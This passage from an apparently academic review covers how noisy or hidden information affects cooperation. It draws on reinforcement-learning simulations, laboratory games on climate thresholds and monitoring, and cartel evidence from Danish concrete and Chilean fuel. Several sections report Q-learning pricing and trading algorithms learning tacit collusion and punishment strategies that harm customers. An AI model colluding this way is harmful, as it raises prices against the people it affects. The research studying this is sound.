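The second environment is a grid of 11 cells, with a reward of 1 for reaching one cell and a penalty of 1 for entering the cell below it. The partly sighted learner can detect only whether there is a wall immediately to its east or west. Its highest average reward is about a tenth of what a fully sighted learner can get. Remembering either its last action or its last wall reading halves the gap between the two learners.

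The two learners also need different settings. A fully sighted learner does well with a high discount factor (δ) and little exploration. The partly sighted learner does better with a δ of 0.4 and more exploration than with a δ of 0.99 and less exploration. Cells that look alike may require different moves, so a learner without memory often needs to randomise, which exploration makes it do. Using the fully sighted learner's best settings for both would make poor sight seem more harmful than it is.

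### When a coarser view earns more

In the third environment, one learner harvests a renewable resource with six to nine stock levels and can take nothing, a little or a lot. Taking a lot earns more immediately than taking a little, but a harvest earns only a tenth as much if the stock is empty or about to become empty. Barfuss and Mann tried every way of merging neighbouring levels into a single reading, which gives 32 possible views of a six-level stock and 256 of a nine-level one.

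Most coarser views lowered the reward, and the coarsest tended to lower it most. A few intermediate views raised it by about 1%. Most coarser views also sped up learning, typically by about 10%. Learning was fastest with views that merged the two lowest levels but kept the next one separate.

By Blackwell's theorem, a decision-maker who plans perfectly can't gain from a coarser view. Barfuss and Mann point out that their result doesn't contradict the theorem, because they study a learning process rather than the best plan. They also have the learner learn to maximise discounted reward, with a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, but score it on its long-run average reward, which gives the distant future as much weight as the present.

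The effect of this mismatch is clearest with eight stock levels. The learner that saw the full state earned the same average reward as the best plan for its discount factor, but the plan with the highest average reward earned about 1.9% more. Any coarser view that did better than full sight must therefore have pushed the learner towards a more patient plan than the best one for its discount factor. Barfuss and Mann say that the successful views generally make the learner act as if it were more patient.

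A designer who wanted that behaviour could simply raise the discount factor. Barfuss and Mann couldn't identify what the best views had in common, so a designer would have to search for a good view in each new environment.

### Two learners in a mixed dilemma

In the fourth environment, two learners play either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt each round, with equal probability regardless of their past actions. Each gets a private reading of which game it is. The setting resembles the bay with the outside buyer, where fully rational players could earn more if neither knew the state.

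With perfect readings, both learners defect in the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt they usually cooperate, though some pairs start from policies that lead to mutual defection. A little noise lowers their reward because they sometimes mistake a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma and defect. Above a critical level of noise, cooperating regardless of the reading becomes stable and earns each learner 5 on average, compared with about 2 just below that level. Private tips in the outside-buyer game had the same pattern of a gradual loss followed by a sudden gain.

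Barfuss and Mann note that theorists have long known of these equilibria. Their new result is that simple learners can reach them. Mutual defection, which earns 0, also remains stable at high noise, so the outcome depends on where a pair starts. With the outside-buyer payoffs, a pair that started by choosing at random would do worse without information, because restraint would be riskier.

If only one learner's readings are noisy, it loses from the start. At high noise it cooperates in both games, while the informed learner still defects in the prisoner's dilemma and earns more than 5. Barfuss and Mann conclude that an outside authority might have to keep all players equally uninformed, because competing individuals are unlikely to evolve shared ignorance by themselves.

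Learning also slows sharply near the critical noise level, so a simulation stopped too early there could fail to show which outcome the learners were approaching.

### Two learners with opposed interests

The last environment is a zero-sum game like a series of penalty kicks. The goalkeeper scores by choosing the same side as the kicker, and the kicker scores otherwise. The first player's choices determine when the two swap roles.

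When both learners can see who has which role, their policies never settle but cycle or move chaotically, and their rewards fluctuate around zero. If their readings of the roles are wrong a quarter of the time, the swings are smaller but continue. If neither learner can tell the two roles apart, their rewards soon settle at zero. The second player can no longer profit by favouring one side, because any gain in one role is cancelled by an equal loss in the other. Hiding the roles makes the learners' behaviour more predictable, but neither learner gains on average.

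Barfuss and Mann held the learning rate, discount factor and intensity of choice fixed during each run. They varied exploration in the first two environments, where it could change the best outcome or decide whether the learner got stuck. They report only one setting each for harvesting and the two games between learners, so the exact noise level at which cooperation becomes stable and the 1% gain from a coarser view may change with the settings.

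### Pricing algorithms that see only the price

Few later studies vary how well learners see the state and then measure cooperation. More of them vary what pricing algorithms can see of each other's moves. (Cooperation here means collusion, which helps the firms at their customers' expense.)

Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, simulated two algorithms in a version of Green and Porter's market, where random shocks to demand could hide a rival's extra output. Both algorithms used Q-learning, the form of temporal-difference learning described above. The table shows how much of the gap between competitive and fully collusive profits the algorithms closed.

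| What the algorithms see of the last round | No demand shocks | Small shocks | Large shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms' outputs | 84.2% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Only the market price | 89.6% | 76.3% | 71.9% |

(With large shocks, the algorithms could also choose from a wider range of outputs.)

Algorithms that saw only the price colluded less than those that saw both outputs, by 3.5 percentage points with small shocks and 12.5 with large ones. Without shocks, however, they colluded 5.4 points more. There are fewer possible prices than pairs of outputs, so these algorithms had fewer estimates to learn. Calzolari and colleagues suggest this could help because each estimate gets more trials and simpler strategies may be easier to coordinate. Excluding this benefit, they estimate that confusing a rival's output with weak demand reduced collusion by about 9 points with small shocks and 17 with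 large ones.

Giving the algorithms a longer memory of past prices did not help them either. With small shocks, algorithms that remembered two rounds closed 75.7% of the gap, about the same as those that remembered one. Those that remembered three closed only 64.5%, probably because they had many more estimates to learn.

The algorithms learned something like Green and Porter's price wars. With only one round of memory, they couldn't track how long a war had lasted. Instead, each responded to a low price with a slightly milder punishment than the one before, so the price gradually rose until the war ended. Learning this took hundreds of thousands of rounds. When the researchers paired trained algorithms with new partners, collusion fell from about 75% of the gap to 40%, then recovered to more than 60% within a few thousand rounds.

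*Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) lets two Q-learning algorithms observe demand. They still collude, and they lower their prices when demand is strong, as Rotemberg and Saloner predicted for rational firms. This pricing pattern breaks down if only one algorithm can see demand.

Timing can also limit what an algorithm can react to. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that collusion is more likely when algorithms can detect and react to a rival's current price, and that randomly varying their update times can reduce collusion.

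### Shared luck and separate luck

How much two learners cooperate may depend strongly on whether the same noise affects both, even if their feedback is equally noisy either way. *Q-learning with biased policy rules* (Compte, 2023) simulates a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each learner sees only its own payoffs. On average, mutual cooperation earns each learner 2 and mutual defection earns 1, while a lone defector earns 2.5 and a lone cooperator earns nothing. In each round, a random draw adds either 5 or nothing to a learner's payoff, and cooperation by either player makes 5 more likely. The learners either share one draw or get separate draws with the same odds.

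| Exploration rate | Mutual cooperation, shared luck | Mutual cooperation, separate luck |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48% | 5% |
| 10% | 23% | 8% |
| 15% | 15% | 9% |
| 20% | 8% | 7% |
| 25% | 6% | 6% |

The two learners escape mutual defection only if they start cooperating at about the same time. A run of shared bad luck makes defection look worse to both, so they may switch together. When their luck is separate, one usually switches while the other is still defecting, and soon goes back to defecting. Once both are cooperating, cooperation lasts about as long whether their luck is shared or separate.

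Without noise, learners that adjusted equally slowly tended to stay in whichever pattern they started with. Shared noise can therefore move a pair out of defection, but it can also end a long period of cooperation.

Compte then let each player add a small fixed bonus to the estimated value of cooperating. Players gained by choosing a positive bonus, and the average payoff in equilibrium rose to between about 1.6 and 1.9, whether luck was shared or separate. So the large difference in the first row of the table is specific to the standard algorithm, which its users would have a reason to change.

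### Caution that looks like a cartel

Noise can also raise profits by distorting what an algorithm learns. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates Q-learning traders that are given an asset's value. These traders earn more as a group if they trade cautiously, because large orders move the price and reveal their information. Other traders place random orders, which add noise to the price.

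In markets with many investors who ignore information about the asset's value, the algorithms' profits were high when noise was low, fell as noise increased, and then rose again. At low noise, the algorithms punished each other by trading aggressively for a while after a large unexpected price movement. At high noise, they stopped doing this but still traded cautiously because of a bias in learning.

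To see how the bias arises, suppose a bold order earns 9 or loses 3 with equal odds, an average of 3, while a cautious order always earns 2. If bad luck pushes the learner's estimate for the bold order below 2, the learner stops placing it except when exploring. The estimate then stays too low because the learner gets little new evidence. Good luck has no such lasting effect, because the learner keeps placing the order and corrects the estimate. Dou and colleagues call the first kind of collusion "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

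The noise changes the traders' profits as well as what they can infer from prices, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better or worse information. It does show why a high payoff alone isn't evidence that players are enforcing an agreement.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test for enforcement directly. They copy a running market, force one trader in the copy to cheat for a single round, and compare how its rival behaves in the two versions. At an ordinary level of noise, Q-learning traders earned more than competitive profits, but the rival didn't react to cheating, and cheating was profitable. At a tenth of that noise, the rival reacted weakly, and cheating was still profitable. Their market has no investors who ignore information. Dou and colleagues likewise found that without enough such investors, algorithms don't learn to punish cheating, however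 low the noise.

### Reputations and hidden states

In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), Geng, Chen and colleagues derive exact conditions under which learners keep cooperating. In one of their games, each learner plays the donation game, with cost c and benefit b, against a series of partners. Those who help get a good reputation and those who refuse get a bad one. A learner sees its partner's reputation with probability q, and treats a partner as good if it can't see. When learners refuse to help partners they know to be bad, helping the others is stable if and only if

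δq > c/b.

A learner who refuses to cooperate saves c now, but with probability q the next partner sees the learner's bad reputation and withholds b. If b is 3, c is 1 and the discount factor δ is 0.9, cooperation can be sustained only if learners see reputations at least 37% of the time. More information about partners therefore makes cooperation easier to sustain here, although this information is about their past behaviour, not the state of the environment.

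In another game, helping brings a benefit of b₁ in the good state and b₂ in the poor one. Any defection leads to the poor state, and mutual cooperation leads back to the good one. The learners see the current state but not each other's moves. Geng and colleagues show that cooperating in both states is stable if δ is greater than c/(b₁ − b₂).

They don't examine the case where the state is hidden, but their formula for the value of an action implies that both learners would learn to defect. Each learner would get the same reading in every round, so the future would look the same whatever it did, as it did to the fisher without a sounder, and defecting saves c at once. In Kleshnina and colleagues' evolving populations, players who couldn't see the state could still cooperate because they remembered the last round's actions.

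Learners may also need to know how far their training has progressed. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies learners that share one neural network and observe only recent actions. Four cooperating neighbours might indicate stable cooperation early in training, but only a chance event among defectors later. Letting the learners also observe the exploration rate and the stage of training delayed the collapse of cooperation at every exploration level, and partly reversed it in some cases.

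### Language models

Few experiments seem to vary how well language-model agents see the condition of a resource they share. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) has six agents contribute to a common fund, and instead varies the risk that they lose their savings if the fund misses its target.

In a test in their trading market, Tran and Yu instructed Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to punish cheating. In the main version, the model responded to a forced cheat by trading more aggressively. When it could see only the total of all orders, including the random ones, it raised false alarms. Its average response to real cheating was then too small to distinguish from zero, and cheating was profitable.

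## Laboratory experiments with people

People come to a laboratory with expectations about each other that learning algorithms lack. They care about fairness, make promises, and often cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even when they play only once. In most experiments on uncertainty about the environment, a group must avoid a danger or share a resource. A few experiments vary what players know about payoffs that change from round to round.

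### A catastrophe at a known or unknown threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students into groups of ten and gave each student €11 to spend on poker chips for a common pool. Each could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each member €0.05, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost about €15. Each student also had €20 that they couldn't spend on chips, so nobody could end up in debt. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

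In some groups the threshold was 150 chips. In others it was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, and a computerised spinning wheel picked it after everyone had bought their chips. The size of the loss was either certain or uncertain in the same way.

| Threshold | Loss to each member | Groups that avoided it | Average chips per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 155.5 |
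| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77.2 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 79.9 |

Suppose the threshold is 150 and everyone else contributes 15 chips. A student's own 15 chips cost €6 and pay back €0.75. Withholding them saves €5.25 but triggers the €15 loss, so the student should contribute. If nobody else contributes, one student can't reach the threshold alone, and each chip costs more than it pays back, so the student should contribute nothing. The game therefore has two equilibria, like a stag hunt. Each student ends up with €32.50 if everyone contributes 15 chips and €16 if nobody contributes. Barrett argues more generally in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that fear of a catastrophe can hold an agreement together without punishment by the other parties.

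An uncertain threshold removes this incentive. Between 100 and 200 chips, each additional chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. Its buyer gains €0.15 from that and the usual €0.05, but an expensive chip costs €1. The ten members together gain €2 from it. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because the group would do best to buy all 200 chips, while each member would rather leave the expensive ones to the others. Without expensive chips, the pool can't exceed 100 and catastrophe is certain, so a selfish student wouldn't buy cheap chips either. Uncertainty about the size of the loss doesn't have this effect, because even a €10 loss is larger than the €5.25 a student saves by contributing nothing.

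The students contributed more than they would have in the selfish equilibrium. When only the threshold was uncertain, 30% contributed nothing, but 36% gave exactly ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply. They also promised more than students who knew the threshold, but contributed less. Their average proposal was 166 chips, compared with 152, and 82% contributed less than they had pledged, compared with 2%. Many used proposals to encourage others, and some thought a target below 200 would be more believable.

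These treatments don't quite measure the value of information, because the known threshold was always 150. To measure it, an experimenter would draw a threshold between 100 and 200 and reveal it to some groups before they chose. In theory, groups could still avoid the catastrophe at every threshold in that range and would again earn €32.50 each on average. But a later experiment suggests that people would find a threshold of 190 harder to meet than one of 150.

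### How much uncertainty people can tolerate

Another expensive chip is worth buying if it lowers the chance of catastrophe enough. For that to hold with a loss of €15, the range of possible thresholds can be no wider than 15/(1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with 500 students in 50 groups.

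| Possible thresholds | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 for the chip that reaches 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Behaviour changed about where the theory predicted. In the 145–155 treatment, the six groups that didn't guarantee their safety still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. No group in the 140–160 treatment avoided it, although the range was only ten chips wider. The first and last rows match the results of the 2012 experiment so closely that they probably come from the same groups, so they shouldn't count as a replication.

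Here, a slightly better estimate of the threshold can make cooperation possible, because each student then knows that their own contribution is likely to matter. In the game with the outside buyer, slightly more accurate private tips could have the opposite effect and destroy cooperation, because the fishers learned from them when they would gain by cheating.

### Repeated contributions and late warnings

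Countries can watch each other's efforts for years, whereas these students chose only once. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) gave 240 people $40 each and had them play in groups of six for ten rounds. In each round a player could contribute $0, $2 or $4, and everyone saw what the others had given. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, each player lost 90% of what they had left. Some groups started with a wide range of possible thresholds and, halfway through, received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

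| What groups knew about the threshold | Average total contribution | Groups that reached $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | $119.0 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 | $101.4 | 30% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109.4 | 40% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124.2 | 70% |

The last column overstates the harm to cooperation. When the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, a group that cared only about its joint earnings would have contributed about $107, because each extra dollar made success more likely but left less money to save. Groups contributed $101, close to that optimum and far above the $11 that Hurlstone and colleagues calculated for selfish players. Uncertainty therefore hardly stopped people from cooperating, but it still cost them a lot, because even a perfectly cooperative group could expect only about $11 per player, compared with $20 when the threshold was known to be $120.

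The precise warning raised contributions significantly. The share of groups reaching $120 also rose, from 30% to 70%, but with only ten groups in each treatment, that rise was not statistically significant. The first two treatments repeated an earlier experiment by Astrid Dannenberg and colleagues, whose groups contributed €121.2 with a known threshold and €101.4 with an uncertain one. They found that uncertainty was especially harmful when players also didn't know the odds of different thresholds.

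The same team, Hurlstone, White and Newell, later recruited 750 people online for *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, with 25 groups of five in each treatment. Each player started with 40 tokens worth £0.50 each. Every group reached the threshold when it was known to be 100 tokens, but only 64% did when it was known to be 150. This may be because players had less to gain from cooperating at the higher threshold. If everyone contributes equally, success leaves each player with 20 tokens at a threshold of 100 but only 10 at a threshold of 150, while a player who gives nothing and suffers the catastrophe keeps 4.

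Groups that knew only that the threshold lay between 50 and 150 contributed about as much as those that knew it was 100. But groups that knew only that it lay between 100 and 200 contributed less than those that knew it was 150, and just 28% of the uncertain groups reached 150. The total contribution that was best for the group under that uncertainty was about 144, so even with full cooperation, many groups would have missed 150.

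The other groups started with a threshold range of 50 to 150 and learned halfway through that the threshold was near 150. They contributed more after this warning, but even when it narrowed the range to 145–155, only 36% of groups reached 150. The warning reduced uncertainty about the threshold but also revealed that it was high, and a group could contribute at most 100 more tokens in the remaining five rounds.

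Barrett and Dannenberg (2013) compared groups facing an uncertain threshold with groups facing only gradual damage. According to Hurlstone and colleagues, the threat of the uncertain threshold led people to contribute more. The two conditions differ in payoffs as well as information, so the comparison doesn't show that people would cooperate less if they knew where the threshold was.

### Sharing a stock of unknown size

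Psychologists have studied a related problem with a shared resource. In the design that David Budescu, Amnon Rapoport and Ramzi Suleiman used in 1990, each member of a group asks for some amount from a common pool. If the requests add up to no more than the pool, everyone gets what they asked for. Otherwise, nobody gets anything.

*On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) summarises the main finding of these experiments, which is that the less certain people are about the size of the pool, the more they tend to overestimate it and take too much. As an explanation, Rapoport and colleagues suggested that people associate a wider range of outcomes with a higher average. Other researchers have suggested optimism, or a bias towards one's own interests.

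Rational players with no such bias could also take too much. Suppose five fishers share a stock that averages 300 tonnes and follow the rules above. If the stock is equally likely to be anywhere between a lowest and a highest value, then in the best equilibrium each fisher asks for one-sixth of the highest value, as long as the requests add up to more than the lowest value.

| Size of the stock | Each asks for | Chance that everyone is paid | Each gets on average | Best joint plan gives each |
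|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 300 | 60 | 100% | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 150 to 450 | 75 | 25% | 18.8 | 33.8 |
| 0 to 600 | 100 | 17% | 16.7 | 30.0 |

When the size of the stock is uncertain, a fisher who asks for one more tonne keeps the whole gain if the stock is large enough, while all five share the risk that it isn't. When everyone knows the size, one extra tonne is certain to ruin whoever asks for it. As with the poker chips, uncertainty removes a sharp penalty for small acts of selfishness.

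High requests alone therefore don't show that people misjudge the stock. An experimenter also has to ask them how large they think it is. *On the Provision of Public Goods* makes a similar point about the experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg, in which free-riding could make collective action collapse without any such bias.

### Knowing whether demand is high

Learning the state can show firms in a market when cheating is most profitable. Rojas tested this in *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, where pairs of students acted as firms. In each round they chose either low output, which was the cooperative choice, or high output. Demand was high in 20% of rounds, medium in 60% and low in 20%. After 30 rounds, each further round had a 25% chance of being the last. The experiment's versions had 464 participants in total.

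The firms faced two main sets of payoffs. In the tempting version, a firm that cheated in high demand earned 43 instead of 26, a gain of 17. If the other firm then stopped cooperating for good, the cheat would lose about 5.3 per round, or 16 in total when each round has a 75% chance of being followed by another. So firms that know demand is high should cheat. If they don't know, cheating gains only 6.7 on average, and they can cooperate in every round. In the less tempting version, a firm that cheated in high demand gained 12 but later lost 22, so the firms could always cooperate. The table shows how often both firms chose low output.

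| Payoffs | Demand known, rival's output seen | Demand unknown, rival's output seen | Demand unknown, only price seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting in high demand | 51% | 59% | 31% |
| Less tempting | 71% | 71% | 41% |

Knowing the level of demand lowered cooperation by 8 percentage points in the version where theory predicted harm, but made no difference in the other. In the tempting version, informed firms cooperated in 43% of high-demand rounds, compared with 56% in medium demand and 59% in low demand. Because cooperation fell most when it was worth most, informed firms also earned roughly 5% less. Hiding the rival's output lowered cooperation far more, by about 30 points with either set of payoffs.

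The test of the theory is imperfect because the game was certain to last 30 rounds. Cheating early on would therefore have lost a player more than the calculation above allows, and patient players could have resisted it even when demand was high. Accounts of the research also conflict. Rojas (2012), in *The Role of Demand Information and Monitoring on Tacit Collusion*, concluded that information about the next period's demand may help firms collude more than monitoring does, especially once players are experienced. That is nearly the reverse of the pattern in the table, so the 8-point benefit of ignorance needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it much.

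Both accounts agree that firms cooperate less when they expect unusually high demand, as Rotemberg and Saloner predicted. Harrington, discussing the work, considered the support for that prediction solid but that for Green and Porter's theory problematic. Firms that saw only the price cooperated less after bad signals, but strategies with endless punishment described their choices better than temporary price wars did.

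A forecast can also make cooperation less risky. In *An Experimental Study of Public Information in the Asymmetric Partnership Game* (Kloosterman, 2019), two people worked in each period on a project that benefited only one of them, and public signals indicated who was likely to benefit later. People put in more effort when the signals were more informative. Kloosterman's theorem that better forecasts can only shrink what players can sustain does not apply to this game, because it mainly covers equilibria in which both players act alike. The best explanation of the choices was how confident a player had to be in their partner before effort became worthwhile. Fishers in the outside-buyer game had a similar reason to prefer knowing the state if they doubted each other.

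### When everyone can see the state change

Experiments on stochastic games have mostly tested whether people take the future into account. Vespa and Wilson (2019), in *Experimenting with the transition rule in dynamic games*, had 252 students play a prisoner's dilemma with a poor state and a good one. After each round, the game had a 75% chance of continuing. Mutual cooperation earned each player $1.00 in the poor state and $1.80 in the good one, while mutual defection earned $0.60 and $1.50. In a difficult version, a lone defector earned $0.50 more in the good state and a lone cooperator earned $0.50 less.

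They compared three rules for how the state changes. Under the first rule in the table below, players reached the good state only if both cooperated, and returned to the poor one only if both defected. The percentages are the share of cooperative choices in the last five of 15 games.

| How the state changes | Easy version | Difficult version |
|---|---|---|
| It depends on the players' choices | 63% | 61% |
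| At random each round | 56% | 38% |
| It stays the same throughout a game | 60% | 35% |

Full cooperation is an equilibrium in every treatment except the two in the lower right, where cooperation fell sharply. People therefore responded to how their choices affected the next state as well as to the immediate payoffs.

Failure to cooperate in the good state also spread to the poor one. When the state never changed within a game, the poor-state game was identical in the easy and difficult versions, yet students cooperated in 64% of poor-state choices in the easy version and only 46% in the difficult one. The gap emerged during the session, as they gained experience of the good state. When the state changed at random, many pairs began by cooperating in the poor state, defected when the good state arrived, and kept defecting after the poor state returned. A state in which cooperation can't last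 may therefore do more harm than theorists would expect from looking only at the best equilibrium.

Players could see the current state in all of these treatments, so Vespa and Wilson didn't test the value of information about it. Their difficult version with random states would be a good one for testing this, because if players couldn't see the state, the temptation would average out over good and poor rounds, and full cooperation would become an equilibrium again. Their first rule would also be useful for a test, because it is one of the 64 transition lists that Kleshnina and colleagues simulated, (1, 1, 0; 1, 0, 0) in their notation, though the payoffs differ.

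Kloosterman (2020), in *Cooperation in stochastic games*, studied how beliefs about future games affect cooperation in the present one. With enough experience, people cooperated more in treatments where those beliefs favoured it. But they also kept cooperating in games where no equilibrium supported it, and responded to each other's past actions in ways that the equilibria didn't predict. People who keep cooperating like this would be harmed less by learning the state than the fully rational firms in the boom and slump example.

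### Seeing the other player's moves through noise

The clearest evidence on noisy monitoring comes from *Collusion as public monitoring becomes noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2009), in which 240 students at Ohio State University played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each round had a 90% chance of leading to another. After each round, both players saw the same number, which tended to be higher if they had cooperated but included random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4β. The noise didn't affect players' earnings, which they learned only after the whole game, so it changed only what they could infer, unlike in some of the simulations.

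The table scales earnings so that mutual defection is 0 and mutual cooperation is 1. The middle column shows the most that players can earn in an equilibrium where both follow the same plan and respond only to the public number.

| Monitoring | Best such equilibrium | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect (β = 0) | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Low noise (β = 1) | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Medium noise (β = 4) | 0.49 | 0.70 |
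| High noise (β = 10) | 0 | 0.47 |
| New partner every round, moves seen | 0 | 0.42 |
| Same partner, no signal | 0 | 0.27 |

People's earnings fell at each step from perfect monitoring to high noise. This result goes further than Kandori's theorem, which shows only that more noise can't enlarge what players can sustain. People earned less than the theoretical maximum when monitoring was good and more than it when monitoring was poor. The excess isn't surprising, since people also cooperated with partners they had just met and would probably not meet again soon.

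Most players seemed to cooperate if the latest number was above some threshold and defect if it was below. When monitoring was perfect, players kept cooperating 94% of the time after mutual cooperation, but only 43% of the time after cooperating with someone who defected. Except under perfect monitoring, numbers from two rounds earlier had no detectable effect, so players weren't using the endless punishments that theorists often assume.

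Noise can also come from mistakes in carrying out a move. Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber studied this in their 2012 article *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*. Players saw what their partner had done but not what the partner had meant to do. Where cooperation was an equilibrium, the successful strategies were lenient (not retaliating after a single defection), and many were forgiving (trying to return to cooperation after a punishment). Leniency makes sense because one bad outcome is weak evidence that the partner meant to defect, but it also lets the partner occasionally defect on purpose without being punished.

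In 2019, Masaki Aoyagi, V. Bhaskar and Guillaume Fréchette compared perfect, public and private monitoring while keeping the payoffs of the underlying game the same. People sustained cooperation in all three cases, even under private monitoring, which is the hardest case for theorists. When signals were noisy, their strategies were more complex and more lenient.

Changing when players can respond has less consistent effects. Aoyagi and Fréchette describe an experiment by Cason and Khan in which delaying accurate news of past contributions made no significant difference to cooperation. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2012) varied how long firms had to wait before changing their output. Responding quickly helps firms deter cheating if they can observe each other's output, but when they see only noisy prices, it may lead them to punish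 on too little evidence. In the experiment, the usual advantage of reacting quickly disappeared under imperfect monitoring.

Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) have since designed an experiment in which the players' actions change how closely their signals are correlated, as in Awaya and Krishna's theory. This separates the accuracy of each signal from how much a player can infer from it about what the other player has seen.

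### Short sessions and small stakes

Most of these experiments paid people about $20 to $35 for a session of an hour or two. That may be enough to show how people respond to a change in information, but the level of cooperation depends heavily on the payoffs the experimenter picks. When people had a new partner every round, Aoyagi and Fréchette found much more cooperation than in two earlier experiments, where cooperation ended at almost 0% and a little more than 5%. They attributed the difference to payoffs they had chosen to encourage cooperation.

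People also need time to learn. In the noisy-monitoring experiment, earnings started at almost the same level in every treatment but clearly differed by the third partner. They then rose in the treatments where cooperation was an equilibrium and fell in the others. If the experiment had stopped after the first partner, it would have shown almost no effect of noise. The students in the Barrett and Dannenberg threshold game had five practice rounds but played for money only once, so their choices may not show what an experienced group would eventually choose.

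People in a group influence each other, so the 400 students in the first threshold experiment provide only 40 independent results, ten for each treatment. Ten groups are enough to detect a drop from eight successes to none, but too few to measure smaller effects reliably. The early-warning experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues had the same problem.

Experimenters also tend to choose payoffs for which theory predicts a difference. Vespa and Wilson made the good state tempting enough for full cooperation to fail, and Rojas did the same with high demand. This is a sensible way to test whether people respond to such temptations, but it can't show how often real firms or fishers face them.

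## Evidence from cartels and markets

Cartels provide evidence about cooperation outside the laboratory, with real stakes. Collusion harms customers, so governments prosecute it, and court files sometimes record what cartel members knew about each other. Governments also order firms to publish prices, usually from a known date, which lets researchers compare prices before and after that date. Researchers rarely see the agreements between firms, so they infer cooperation from prices or profit margins, which can rise for other reasons.

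### Publishing secret discounts

Danish concrete makers used to post list prices but give individual customers large, confidential discounts. Denmark's competition authority expected buyers to shop around more if they knew what others paid. In October 1993 it decided to collect invoice prices for two grades of concrete from 18 plants in three regions and publish each plant's prices about once a quarter.

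*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) reports that average prices then rose by 15–20% within a year, while annual inflation was only 1–2%. The change was clearest around Aarhus, where four plants that supplied the city raised their prices by 20–25% between the authority's first release of figures in April 1994 and its second in early July. Their prices had varied by up to 30% around the average, but by the end of the data they were within 2–4% of it.

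Concrete hardens quickly, so a plant can rarely deliver farther than about 20 miles and has few rivals. While discounts were secret, a firm could win a rival's customer without the rival finding out why. Suppose two equal firms with a discount factor of δ sell the same product and take k rounds to discover a secret price cut. They can sustain the full price only if δᵏ is at least 1/2. If δ is 0.9, they must discover a cut within six rounds.

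Albaek and colleagues considered whether a recovery in construction could explain the rise in prices. Concrete production grew by almost 20% in 1994 but was still below its 1991 level. Plants also had plenty of spare capacity, wages and energy prices barely moved, and cement got cheaper. Prices rose less in Copenhagen, where the authority covered only half the plants, and in northern Jutland, where plants had few close rivals to watch. This fits the collusion explanation, but three regions are too few to test it.

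The study's prices start in January 1994, only three months before the first release, because the authority refused to share older ones. The study also has no prices from regions that the scheme left out. Prices could also have risen and converged without collusion. Once every builder could see the largest discounts, a firm that gave one customer a discount could expect others to demand it too, and that alone could make firms stop giving large discounts. The authority stopped publishing the figures in 1996.

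### Fuel prices on a public website

Chile provides a better comparison because it introduced price disclosure region by region, between March and July 2012. Filling stations had to post their prices on a government website and update them within 15 minutes of any change at the pump. Luco (2018), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, compared stations that had started disclosing with stations in regions that had not. Disclosure raised margins by about 9% on average, and the estimate stayed between 8% and 11% when any one of the six cities in the data was left out.

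The change in margins varied widely around the average, from a rise of about 12% in the poorest neighbourhoods to a fall of about 4% in the richest. Data from a smartphone app suggest this is because drivers in richer areas searched for prices more often. Margins rose with the number of searches where drivers searched little, but fell with it where they searched a lot.

The same website could raise or lower prices. In a simple example, two stations get fuel for free and sell it to drivers who will pay up to 1 per litre. Some drivers compare prices and go to the cheaper station, and the rest pick a station at random. If the stations compete, the average price that drivers pay is 1 minus the share who compare. If the stations collude, everyone pays 1. With a weekly δ of 0.9, they can collude only if they notice each other's price cuts within six weeks. The table assumes that they collude whenever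 they can.

| Who uses the website | Drivers who compare prices | Weeks to notice a price cut | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20% | 8 | 0.80 |
| Only stations | 20% | 1 | 1.00 |
| Only drivers | 50% | 8 | 0.50 |
| Both | 50% | 1 | 1.00 |

In the last row, informed drivers don't help because they raise the gain from cheating and the cost of a price war by the same amount. In Luco's own model, stations differ in location and quality, and informed drivers also lower the prices that colluding stations can sustain. That fits the finding that margins fell where people searched most.

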